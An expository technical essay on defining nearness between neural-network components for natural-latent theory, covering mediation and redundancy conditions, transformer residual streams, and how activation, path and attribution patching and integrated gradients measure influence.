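# Measuring nearness inside neural networks by the effects of interventions

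## Natural latents and the distance they assume

A trained neural network is a large collection of simple parts that pass numbers to one another. To learn how much one part affects another, researchers replace the first part's output with a different value, let the rest of the network run as usual, and record how much the second part's output changes. One proposal is to use this change as a measure of nearness, so that two parts count as near if changing one strongly affects the other, and as far apart if it has almost no effect.

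The need for such a measure comes from the theory of natural latents, a mathematical account of why some concepts are better than others. A latent is a variable that is not directly observed but is introduced to explain variables that are. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates the idea with a mixed sample of tulips and sunflowers. The tall plants are yellow and the short ones are red, and species explains why height and colour go together. Species is a natural latent because it captures all of the information that height and colour share, and only that information. In larger systems, the theory mostly concerns information shared by parts that are far apart. In a gas or a photograph, physical space determines which parts those are. A neural network has no such space, so anyone looking for natural latents inside one must first define "far apart".

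### The two conditions

The definition uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(X)$ of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value in bits (one bit for a fair coin flip), and $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after learning $X$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ measures how poorly a probability distribution $Q$ approximates another, $P$, and is zero only when the two are the same.

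Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from observed variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ and a latent $\Lambda$. The mediation condition holds if the observed variables are independent of one another for anyone who knows $\Lambda$. In that case the joint distribution factorizes into $P[\Lambda]\prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda]$. Real cases are approximate, and the error is the divergence from this product:

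$$D_{KL}\Big(P[X, \Lambda] \;\Big\|\; P[\Lambda]\prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda]\Big) \le \epsilon$$

With only two observed variables, the left-hand side equals the information that $X_1$ still gives about $X_2$ to someone who already knows $\Lambda$. The redundancy condition holds if each observed variable is enough, by itself, to determine the latent:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

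A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Either condition alone is easy to meet. A constant satisfies redundancy over any variables, since its value is always known, and a full copy of $X_1$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Meeting both is harder, and for many distributions no latent does. In the exact case with two variables, redundancy requires functions such that $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with certainty, and mediation requires that $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent given that shared value.

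Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium in a closed container, divided into chunks that are large compared with a molecule and small compared with the container. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds to a good approximation. Mediation also holds approximately. Given the temperature, the exact state of the molecules in one chunk barely helps predict the state of another, because chaotic collisions scramble such detail on the way. Wentworth and Lorell expect mediation only for chunks that are not too close together in space, since touching chunks share more than a temperature, for example a pressure wave passing through both.

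### Why a mediator determines whatever the parts hold redundantly

The central theorem relates two latents over the same observed variables. If $\Lambda$ satisfies the mediation condition, and some other latent $\Lambda'$ satisfies the redundancy condition, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. With approximation errors $\epsilon_{med}$ and $\epsilon_{red}$,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

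Intuitively, all information common to $X_1$ and $X_2$ has to pass through the mediator, and $\Lambda'$ is common to both. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves this in a few lines. Someone who knows $\Lambda$ may still be unsure of $\Lambda'$. Learning $X_1$ would leave at most $\epsilon_{red}$ of that uncertainty, because $X_1$ nearly determines $\Lambda'$. The uncertainty it would remove is the information $X_1$ gives about $\Lambda'$ once $\Lambda$ is known. Because $X_2$ also nearly determines $\Lambda'$, this is at most $\epsilon_{red}$ more than the information $X_1$ gives about $X_2$, which mediation limits to $\epsilon_{med}$.

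In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

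A natural latent is both a mediator and redundantly held, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundantly held latent. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundantly held latent. Two natural latents over the same variables therefore determine each other and differ only in labelling.

This makes the theorem relevant to translation. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same observations but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since both are trivial mediators, so $X_1$ alone must determine Alice's latent, and so must $X_2$ alone. This is the redundancy condition. The motivating cases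 include people of different cultures, a scientific theory and its successor, and a human and an AI system. A human who wants to ask an AI system about trees, or give it a goal that involves them, needs some assurance that the system's internal variables contain the human concept.

The guarantee requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the observed variables. In the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, one of the authors conceded that the theorems are not always robust when the agents agree only roughly. The theorems also guarantee only that a function exists, and it may be infeasible to compute. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's earlier work, illustrates this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to perform and preserves all the original information but is practically impossible to undo. Bob's concept could likewise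 contain Alice's in a form that is practically impossible to recover.

### Where distance enters

The two conditions don't mention distance. Two earlier results of Wentworth's, from which the theory grew, use it explicitly, and the 2025 theorems use it less visibly.

The first of the earlier results is the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line of players. It applies to a chain of nested Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two sides of a system, so that the sides are independent given the values of those variables. For example, if we measure a toaster's temperature from the air some way off, successive shells of air around the toaster form a chain of blankets $M_1, M_2, \ldots$, and all information about the toaster has to cross each one. The information that $M_n$ carries about the source cannot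 increase as $n$ grows, and it cannot fall below zero, so it levels off. Far along the chain, each blanket therefore carries almost all the information about the source that the previous one did. Wentworth argues that this can happen only through a constraint $f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$, meaning some quantity that is equal from one blanket to the next. This $f_n$ can be the beliefs about the source that an observer would form from $M_n$, since neighbouring blankets that contain the same information must lead to the same beliefs. Any information about the source that no such constraint carries is eventually lost.

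If the blankets are snapshots of all the molecules in a box of gas at successive times, the conserved quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which are the variables physicists use to describe a gas. The constraint may also hold only in the limit. For example, someone could cut two pieces of string to match a third, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. No single piece preserves the original length, but the averages of successive generations get closer and closer together, so they carry a noisy record of that length through all the generations.

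Distance here is a count of blankets, so it depends on where one draws them. *Natural Abstractions* points out that the resulting abstraction also depends on this choice. Shells of air around a toaster and snapshots of a gas single out different quantities because they define "far" differently. Wentworth has also defined redundant information as whatever survives repeated resampling of the variables, which removes the blankets but still requires choosing the variables. The review also objects that the theorem concerns an infinite limit, whereas useful concepts apply at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. A theory of useful concepts therefore needs a distance with a scale, so that one can ask what is shared at one range and lost at another.

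Counting steps can also mislead because two parts are separated only by the information lost between them. Starlight crosses light-years of space, and so in principle a vast number of blankets, but it reaches the eye with its information almost intact, so for the purposes of the theorem the star might as well be one step away.

The second result, the Lightcone Theorem, does not need the infinite limit and uses a plain graph distance. The variables of a system are nodes, with an edge between any two that depend on each other directly, and the distance between two sets of variables is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. A Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly redraws variables at random, each conditional on the current values of its neighbours, is run from a typical state $X^0$. After $T$ steps, the state of a region depends only on $X^0$ and on random draws made fewer than $T$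 edges away. Two regions at least $2T$ apart depend on no draws in common, so they are exactly independent given $X^0$, even for finite $T$.

So $X^0$ is a mediator for any collection of regions that are at least $2T$ apart. Since $X^0$ is a state of the entire system, Wentworth planned to compress it into a smaller latent that keeps only what matters for the final state. The regions can be chosen freely as long as they are far enough apart. Wentworth expects different choices to give roughly the same latent when $T$ is large, but he has no proof of this. A long path also doesn't guarantee that two variables have little in common. If $A$ and $B$ sit at opposite ends of a long chain of perfect copies, they always have the same value. The Lightcone Theorem still holds for them, because the starting state contains the shared value, but no information is lost along the chain, as in the starlight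 problem.

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems don't use blankets or graphs. They require only that the two agents agree on some way to split what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell say they usually picture the two as separate in time or space, but that the mathematics doesn't require this. Any assumption about distance now enters through the choice of split.

The natural latent depends heavily on that choice. If $X_2$ is a perfect copy of $X_1$, then $\Lambda = X_1$ satisfies both conditions with no error, and the natural latent is the whole of $X_1$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, the natural latent is a constant. Neither latent is interesting. The interesting ones appear when the two parts are far enough apart to have lost their incidental overlap but still have something in common, like chunks of the gas with some space between them. Wentworth and Lorell give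 a similar example in time, a random process whose state has one component that almost certainly stays the same over $T$ steps and another that the process thoroughly mixes. The conserved component is approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last, provided $T$ is long enough for the mixing to happen.

In some systems, it doesn't matter which variables are grouped together. Given the bias of a die, all rolls are independent of each other, so every grouping of the rolls gives a valid mediator. Wentworth and Lorell prefer two groups of 500 rolls over 1,000 single rolls only because their error bounds grow with the number of variables. A neural network is much more like the gas than the die, because its parts overlap a good deal and some are nearly copies of others.

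### What a transformer's wiring leaves open

A coauthor of the 2025 theorems, replying to a question about applications under *Natural Latents*, wrote that anyone who tries to apply any of this directly to large language models is probably very deeply confused about natural abstractions, and about language and agency too. The warning deserves some weight as a comment on what the theory is for, but there is no mathematical obstacle to applying it. When a network runs on inputs drawn from some distribution, the output of each part is a random variable, and the two conditions apply to it as they would to any other. One must still choose which of these variables should play the roles of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

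Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, a small network of neurons that works on one position at a time. A head at a given position can use information only from that position and earlier ones. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons are examples of components, which are parts whose output a researcher can record and replace.

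The most important feature of this design for distance is how components communicate. Each one adds its output to the vector at its position, and later components take their input from the running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream, which components "read" from and "write" to, and describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The prediction comes from the final state of the stream, so every component, however early, contributes a term directly to the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expands a simplified model with two layers of one head each into four paths from input to output: one through neither head, one through each head alone, and one through both.

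Path length, the distance used in the Lightcone Theorem, gives almost no information in a transformer. If we draw an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input, each component has an edge to every component in every later layer at the same position. To reach a later position, information must pass through an attention head, which makes two edges. These path lengths are the same in a three-layer model as in GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Because hardly any two components are more than a couple of edges apart, the theorem could guarantee independence only for a sampler that has barely started to run, whose initial state still contains nearly all the information.

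One could instead measure distance in layers, so that a component in layer 3 is far from one in layer 30. The full residual stream after each layer, taken over all positions, even forms a chain of nested Markov blankets, since in a standard transformer everything that later layers receive must pass through it. But according to Elhage and colleagues, information that a component adds to the stream stays in its subspace, or set of directions, unless another layer actively removes it. Each layer's stream is thus largely a copy of the previous one with something added. If a researcher chose two consecutive streams as $X_1$ and $X_2$, the natural latent would be close to the entire stream, which is the degenerate case above. Even choosing streams many layers apart might filter out very little.

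The same linear structure lets Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later one. The products, which they call "virtual weights", connect the two layers directly, no matter how many others lie between. Components may also have no connection even when their layers are adjacent. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. The number of layers between two components is therefore a poor measure of how strongly they are connected.

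Virtual weights give a finer measure than counting edges, since they distinguish a connection that the model could use from one that exists only on the diagram. Ferrando and colleagues describe a composition score for two heads, taken from Elhage and colleagues, which is the size of the product of the heads' weight matrices divided by the size of each matrix. A high score means that the later head is well placed to read what the earlier one writes. But the score measures only capacity, because the weights are the same for every input and the earlier head may write nothing of consequence on the inputs under study. The score also leaves out what happens between the two heads. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons erase what an earlier component has written to the stream by reading it and writing its negative. Where that happens, two components could have a high score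 even though no information passes from one to the other.

Newer designs weaken the link between wiring and influence further. In a standard residual stream, an early output remains in the sum, but a later layer cannot select it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example of layer 30, which cannot pick out the output of layer 3. Attention Residuals, a method from the Kimi Team, makes this selection possible. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that the method replaces the plain sum of all earlier outputs $v_i$ in the input to layer $l$ with a weighted sum $\sum_{i<l} \alpha_{l,i} v_i$. The weights are positive, add up to one and depend on the earlier outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model that uses a version of this method. It groups layers into blocks of eight, and each layer draws on the totals of the completed blocks and the running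 total of its own block. The model computes the weights afresh for each token, so the strength of the connection between two layers is no longer a fixed property of the network, and a pair that is close on one token may be distant on the next. Each blanket in the chain now has to include the stored totals of all earlier blocks, and these totals do not fade.

A usable distance must therefore come from what the network does on actual inputs. It has to identify which parts count as separate, and above all it must not treat near-duplicates, such as the stream at two neighbouring layers, as independent evidence of the same latent. It also can't assume the latents it is meant to help find. If two components counted as far apart whenever they were independent given some favoured $\Lambda$, the mediation condition would hold for every pair of distant components by definition, and no experiment could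 count against $\Lambda$. This problem doesn't arise for the gas, because an experimenter can measure the gap between two chunks with a ruler, without any notion of temperature.

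## How patching measures the influence of one component

Activation patching is a widely used way to replace a component's output. It substitutes the output that the same component gave on a different input, so the new value is one the component actually takes, unlike a zero or random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names.

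### One experiment, step by step

The experiment needs two inputs that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the clean input "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted input, Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and much of the evidence below comes from it.

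The researcher also chooses a readout, the number used to measure the effect. Nanda's readout is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Any part of the network that only helps predict that a name comes next raises both logits equally, so its contribution cancels.

Next, the researcher runs the model on the clean input and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted input, but replaces the chosen component's activation with the stored one, and the rest of the network computes from the new value. The effect of the patch is the readout in this run minus the readout in a corrupted run without the patch.

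Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the position of the giver's name made a difference. After a fairly sharp transition at layers 7 and 8, only patches at the last position did. Patches at the positions in between never mattered. The experiment shows where the information about the giver's name is at each layer, but not what the network computes from it.

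### Noising and denoising

Nanda's example is a case of denoising, in which a clean activation goes into a corrupted run. Noising is the reverse: a corrupted activation goes into a clean run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's effect by noising. For a clean input $x$, a corrupted input $x'$ and a readout $F$, the effect of component $u$ is

$$I(u) = F\big(x \mid \text{do}(u \leftarrow u(x'))\big) - F(x)$$

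Here $u(x')$ is the component's activation on the corrupted input, and "do" means the researcher sets the activation to that value instead of letting the network compute it. Kramár and colleagues average this quantity over many pairs of inputs and take the absolute value.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose the readout is high whenever at least one of two components carries a signal. Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal, but denoising either one fully restores the readout. If the readout needs both signals, noising either component destroys it, and denoising only one has no effect. Nanda therefore uses denoising to test whether an activation is sufficient and noising to test whether it is necessary. The measured effect of one component thus depends on the state of the others, which is called an interaction.

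Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used both removal and patching on Pythia-410M. Their prompts differed in how often two symbols occurred, which shifted the model's preference between two answer words. With one ordering of the symbols, a single attention head accounted for nearly all of the shift. Setting its output to zero removed 91% of the shift, and patching in its average output from the other kind of prompt reproduced the shift with a 97% match. With another ordering, the best set of twelve heads reached only 66% on removal and 76% on recovery. Li and colleagues use both tests because the shift can also disappear simply because the intervention disrupted the model.

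### From the output to another component

With a logit difference as the readout, patching measures how important a component is for the model's answer. Nearness concerns two components, so the readout has to be inside the network. Nanda suggests an internal readout for a different reason, which is that in a model with a hundred or more layers, it may be easier to explain one late neuron first and work backwards than to trace a whole path from input to output. The readout can then be that neuron's activation, or a head's attention to a particular token.

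For a component $u$ and a later component $v$, the influence of $u$ on $v$ is the size of the change in $v$'s activation:

$$I(u \to v) = \big\| v\big(x \mid \text{do}(u \leftarrow u(x'))\big) - v(x) \big\|$$

Influence is an absolute difference for a single neuron and the length of a vector for a head or an MLP layer. A component's influence on another component can differ greatly from its importance for the output. Two heads may both be essential to the answer without affecting each other, and a head may strongly change a later head whose output the rest of the network does not use.

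### Direct and total effects

Influence can travel by more than one route. In the smallest example, $A$ feeds into $B$ and $C$, and $B$ also feeds into $C$:

```
        B
      ↗   ↘
    A  ──→  C
```

Let $B = -0.9A$ and $C = A + B$, so that $B$ erases most of what $A$ has written, as Elhage and colleagues suspect some heads and neurons do. If a researcher changes $A$ from 0 to 1 and lets everything else respond, $C$ rises by 0.1, which is the total effect. If the researcher holds $B$ at its old value, $C$ rises by 1, which is the direct effect along the edge from $A$ to $C$. The route through $B$ contributes the difference, −0.9. $A$ and $C$ are therefore close neighbours when measured by the direct effect but nearly unconnected when measured by the total effect. Like the direct effect, a composition score computed from the weights leaves out $B$.

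Ordinary activation patching measures total effects. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to isolate one edge, as part of its study of the circuit (the subnetwork responsible for a task) behind indirect object identification. The researcher runs the model on the original input, gives the sending head its activation from the other input, and freezes all other heads at their original values. The receiving head then produces the activation it would have if only the sender's contribution to its input had changed. The researcher saves this activation, patches it into a final run on the original input, and measures how the logits change. To measure the influence on the receiver itself, the researcher can skip the final run and compare the saved activation with the original one.

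Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components the researcher freezes. This procedure recomputes the MLP layers, so its "direct" effect includes routes through them. Nanda describes a stricter version that relies on the residual stream being a sum. In that version, the researcher subtracts the sender's old output from the receiver's input, adds the new one, and changes no other component's input.

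Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths by copying parts of the network until each path has its own copy of the input. A network of two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ with a residual stream becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. Feeding the corrupted input to $x_3$ alone changes only the path that runs through both layers.

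Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each head has query and key inputs, which determine the positions it attends to, and a value input, which determines what it copies from them. For the value input, the hypothesis that only the direct path from the copied token matters explained 64.1% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding the eight routes that pass through a first-layer head at the same position raised this to 86.2%. For the query input, the corresponding addition raised the figure from 48.7% to 72.6%. Indirect routes therefore accounted for much of the influence, even in a two-layer network.

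### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Exact patching needs a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, if each neuron is counted once per position. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead of doing all these runs.

To derive it, hold the clean input fixed and treat the readout as a function $F(a)$ of one component's activation. The clean value is $a$ and the patched value is $a' = a + \delta$. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

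$$F(a') - F(a) = \delta \cdot \nabla F(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \ldots$$

The gradient $\nabla F(a)$ is the slope of the readout in each direction of the activation, and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how that slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\hat{I}(u) = \big(u(x') - u(x)\big) \cdot \nabla_u F(x)$$

A first-order estimate of a patch's effect is the patched activation minus the clean one, multiplied by the gradient of the readout at the clean run. For denoising, the gradient comes from the corrupted run instead.

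Attribution patching needs two forward passes to obtain the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradient of the readout with respect to every activation. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

Attribution patching can also estimate the effect of a single edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, which counts only effects that pass through the receiver. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy scored every edge of a network this way, pruned the weakest, and identified circuits better than existing automatic methods did. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, each of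 which would need its own forward pass without this approximation.

The gradient method saves computation when there are many sources and one readout. One backward pass estimates the effects of all components on a single number. A patched forward pass gives the exact total effects of one component on everything after it, if the researcher records the later activations. A full table of total effects among $n$ components therefore takes $n$ patched runs for each pair of inputs. The gradient method needs about one backward pass per readout, and more if the components' outputs are vectors. It saves a great deal of computation in finding what lies near a particular neuron, but little or none in measuring every pairwise influence among a model's heads.

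### A strong connection that looks remote

The estimate fails when the slope at the clean run is far from the average slope between the clean and patched values. Suppose the readout is $\tanh(h)$, which is steep around 0 and flattens out towards 1. A patch that moves $h$ from 3 to 0 lowers the readout from 0.995 to 0. The slope at 3 is $1 - \tanh^2(3) \approx 0.0099$, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only $3 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.030$. This estimate is about 34 times too small and makes a strongly connected component appear remote. For a patch from 0 to 3, the starting slope is 1, so the estimate is 3, which is about three times too large. The estimated effect is therefore about a hundred times larger in one direction than in the other, although the exact effect has the same size in both.

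Attention heads contain a function of this shape, the softmax, which converts attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes in the scores have hardly any effect, but a large change could shift its attention entirely to other tokens. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially. To correct this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

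Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a component, causes a similar error. Lengthening the stream without changing its direction has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs in GPT-2 Small but bad for whole residual streams and for the first MLP layer, where the patch changes a large part of the stream.

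A gradient estimate can also miss an effect when the effects along different routes nearly cancel. In the three-node example, the total effect of 0.1 is the sum of 1 and −0.9. If the gradient overstates the effect through $B$ by a tenth, the estimated total becomes $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce such errors by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

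*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a head that detects duplicate tokens in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. Exact patching ranks it 7th among all heads on this task, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th.

Zhang and Wang also looked for where the errors arise. The curvature of the whole network downstream of the patched neuron was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature left errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction. They instead add the second term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. This moves the duplicate-token head up to 12th place. In the $\tanh$ example, it raises the estimate from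 0.030 to only 0.118, because the curvature at 3 contains little information about the steep part of the curve near 0.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

Integrated gradients evaluates the slope at many points between the two activations and uses the average:

$$\hat{I}_{IG}(u) = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla F(a + t\delta)\, dt$$

For a single component with everything upstream held fixed, the average slope times the change in activation equals the exact effect, since integrating the slope gives the total change in output. In the $\tanh$ example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is about 0.332, so the effect is 0.995. Estimating the average from just five slopes, at $h = 0.3$, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, gives the same effect to three decimals.

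The method requires one gradient per step for every component, because each component has its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten steps for the heads of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 days of GPU time per task.

A version that needs less compute moves the input in small steps from corrupted to clean and collects the gradients of all components from the same few runs. It fixes the $\tanh$ case if $h$ changes steadily with the input, but it is no longer exact for a single component because all the others change too. A second version interpolates the activations one layer at a time, so the compute it needs grows with the number of layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives near-zero gradients at the clean activation as the reason for using such averages. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes both plain and integrated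 edge scores so that users can check one against the other.

### How accurate the estimates are

The most direct test compares each estimate with exact patching. Zhang and Wang did this for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they divided the average error by the range of all exact effects. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

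| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction, one step | Second-order correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
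| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |

On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single second-order step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, every method left an error above 30% in all five models. Integrating along a component's own path becomes exact as the number of steps grows, so ten steps were presumably too few for these patches, which were made by replacing a word with a random token.

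Averaging over more prompts does not necessarily make attribution patching more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign from prompt to prompt, so averaging does not cancel it. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors recur, researchers can measure some effects exactly on a few prompts and use the errors they find to correct the averages over other prompts. This reduced the error on factual completion by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of those models, it raised the error on indirect object identification by 52%, so the corrections need checking on each task.

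The larger public benchmarks test the circuits that each method finds. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses each method to rank a model's edges and builds circuits of several sizes from the top-ranked edges. It patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting input and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. The score is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is best. For a model trained to contain a known circuit, *MIB* measures how well the method's edge scores separate the circuit's true edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect.

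| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

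Integrated gradients over inputs had the best average across all models and tasks, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still cites it as the best on this benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit. It has no approximation error, so inaccurate estimates of single effects cannot explain this result. Mueller and colleagues point out that they had to use fewer examples for it, and that the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

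*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in the 2025 competition built on the benchmark mostly improved their results by combining or filtering scores. One team averaged three gradient-based scores with a learned pruning mask and reached 0.04 on Qwen-2.5's multiple-choice task. Another found that some edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others, and discarded those with unstable signs. Its circuits scored 0.01 on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09.

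A good circuit score is weak evidence that a method estimates single effects accurately. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which changes the gradient of the softmax to approximate the effect of perturbing several attention scores at once. GIM had the best results at the time on the benchmark's circuit track. But when Zhang and Wang compared it with exact patching of single heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. Exact patching is the relevant comparison for influence between two components, unless the definition of nearness includes joint changes.

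Underestimates are the more harmful error for someone choosing variables that are far apart. If two heads are strongly connected but the gradient between them is close to zero, the researcher may treat them as distant and mistake information they share locally for information that persists over a distance. Kramár and colleagues recommend the usual safeguard of ranking components by attribution patching and checking the top of the list with exact patching, which removes false positives but misses any strong effects that were ranked low. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical bound on the size of any effect they have missed. A researcher who wants to call two components distant needs this second check more than the first, or can patch the chosen pairs exactly, since there will usually be few of them.

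## Turning influence into a distance

Two components of a network can share information without influencing each other, because all the components receive the same input. Shared information can therefore be a misleading measure of nearness, although it would be the easiest to compute, since it requires only recordings of ordinary runs. For example, a network might count the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two separate tracks that never exchange a signal. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training pictures, the two counts rise and fall together. The tracks then have high mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one variable provides about another, even though changing one track would not affect the other.

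Subtracting whatever the input explains overcorrects. The input fixes every activation, so once the input is known, no component gives any more information about any other. Suppose the input is 12, component $B$ divides it by 3, and component $C$ adds $B$'s result to the input. $C$ outputs 16 only because it receives 4 from $B$. But anyone who knows the input can work out the 4, so the mutual information of $B$ and $C$ given the input is zero, as it is for every other pair of components.

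### Information that crosses an intervention

One proposal for neural networks keeps the formula for mutual information but replaces ordinary conditioning with an intervention. The researcher records the values that $B$ takes in ordinary runs, draws one of them at random, sets $B$ to it while the network processes an unrelated input, and records $C$. Over many draws this gives

$$I(B \to C) = \sum_b P(b) \sum_c P(c \mid \text{do}(b)) \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid \text{do}(b))}{\sum_{b'} P(b')\, P(c \mid \text{do}(b'))}$$

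This is the number of bits that $C$ provides about which value the researcher put into $B$. For the ducks and shadows it is zero. The experiment is activation patching with a randomly chosen second input, but the result is measured in bits. The influence $I(u \to v)$ defined earlier grows with the size of the change in the receiver, whereas the number of bits depends on how reliably the change identifies its cause. A tiny change can therefore give many bits if nothing else disturbs $C$.

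*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) defines this quantity for causal networks in general and calls it information flow. The definition also lets the researcher hold another set of variables $S$ fixed by intervention, and averages the result over the values of $S$. The flow measures the total effect if $S$ is empty, and the direct effect if $S$ contains every variable except $B$ and $C$.

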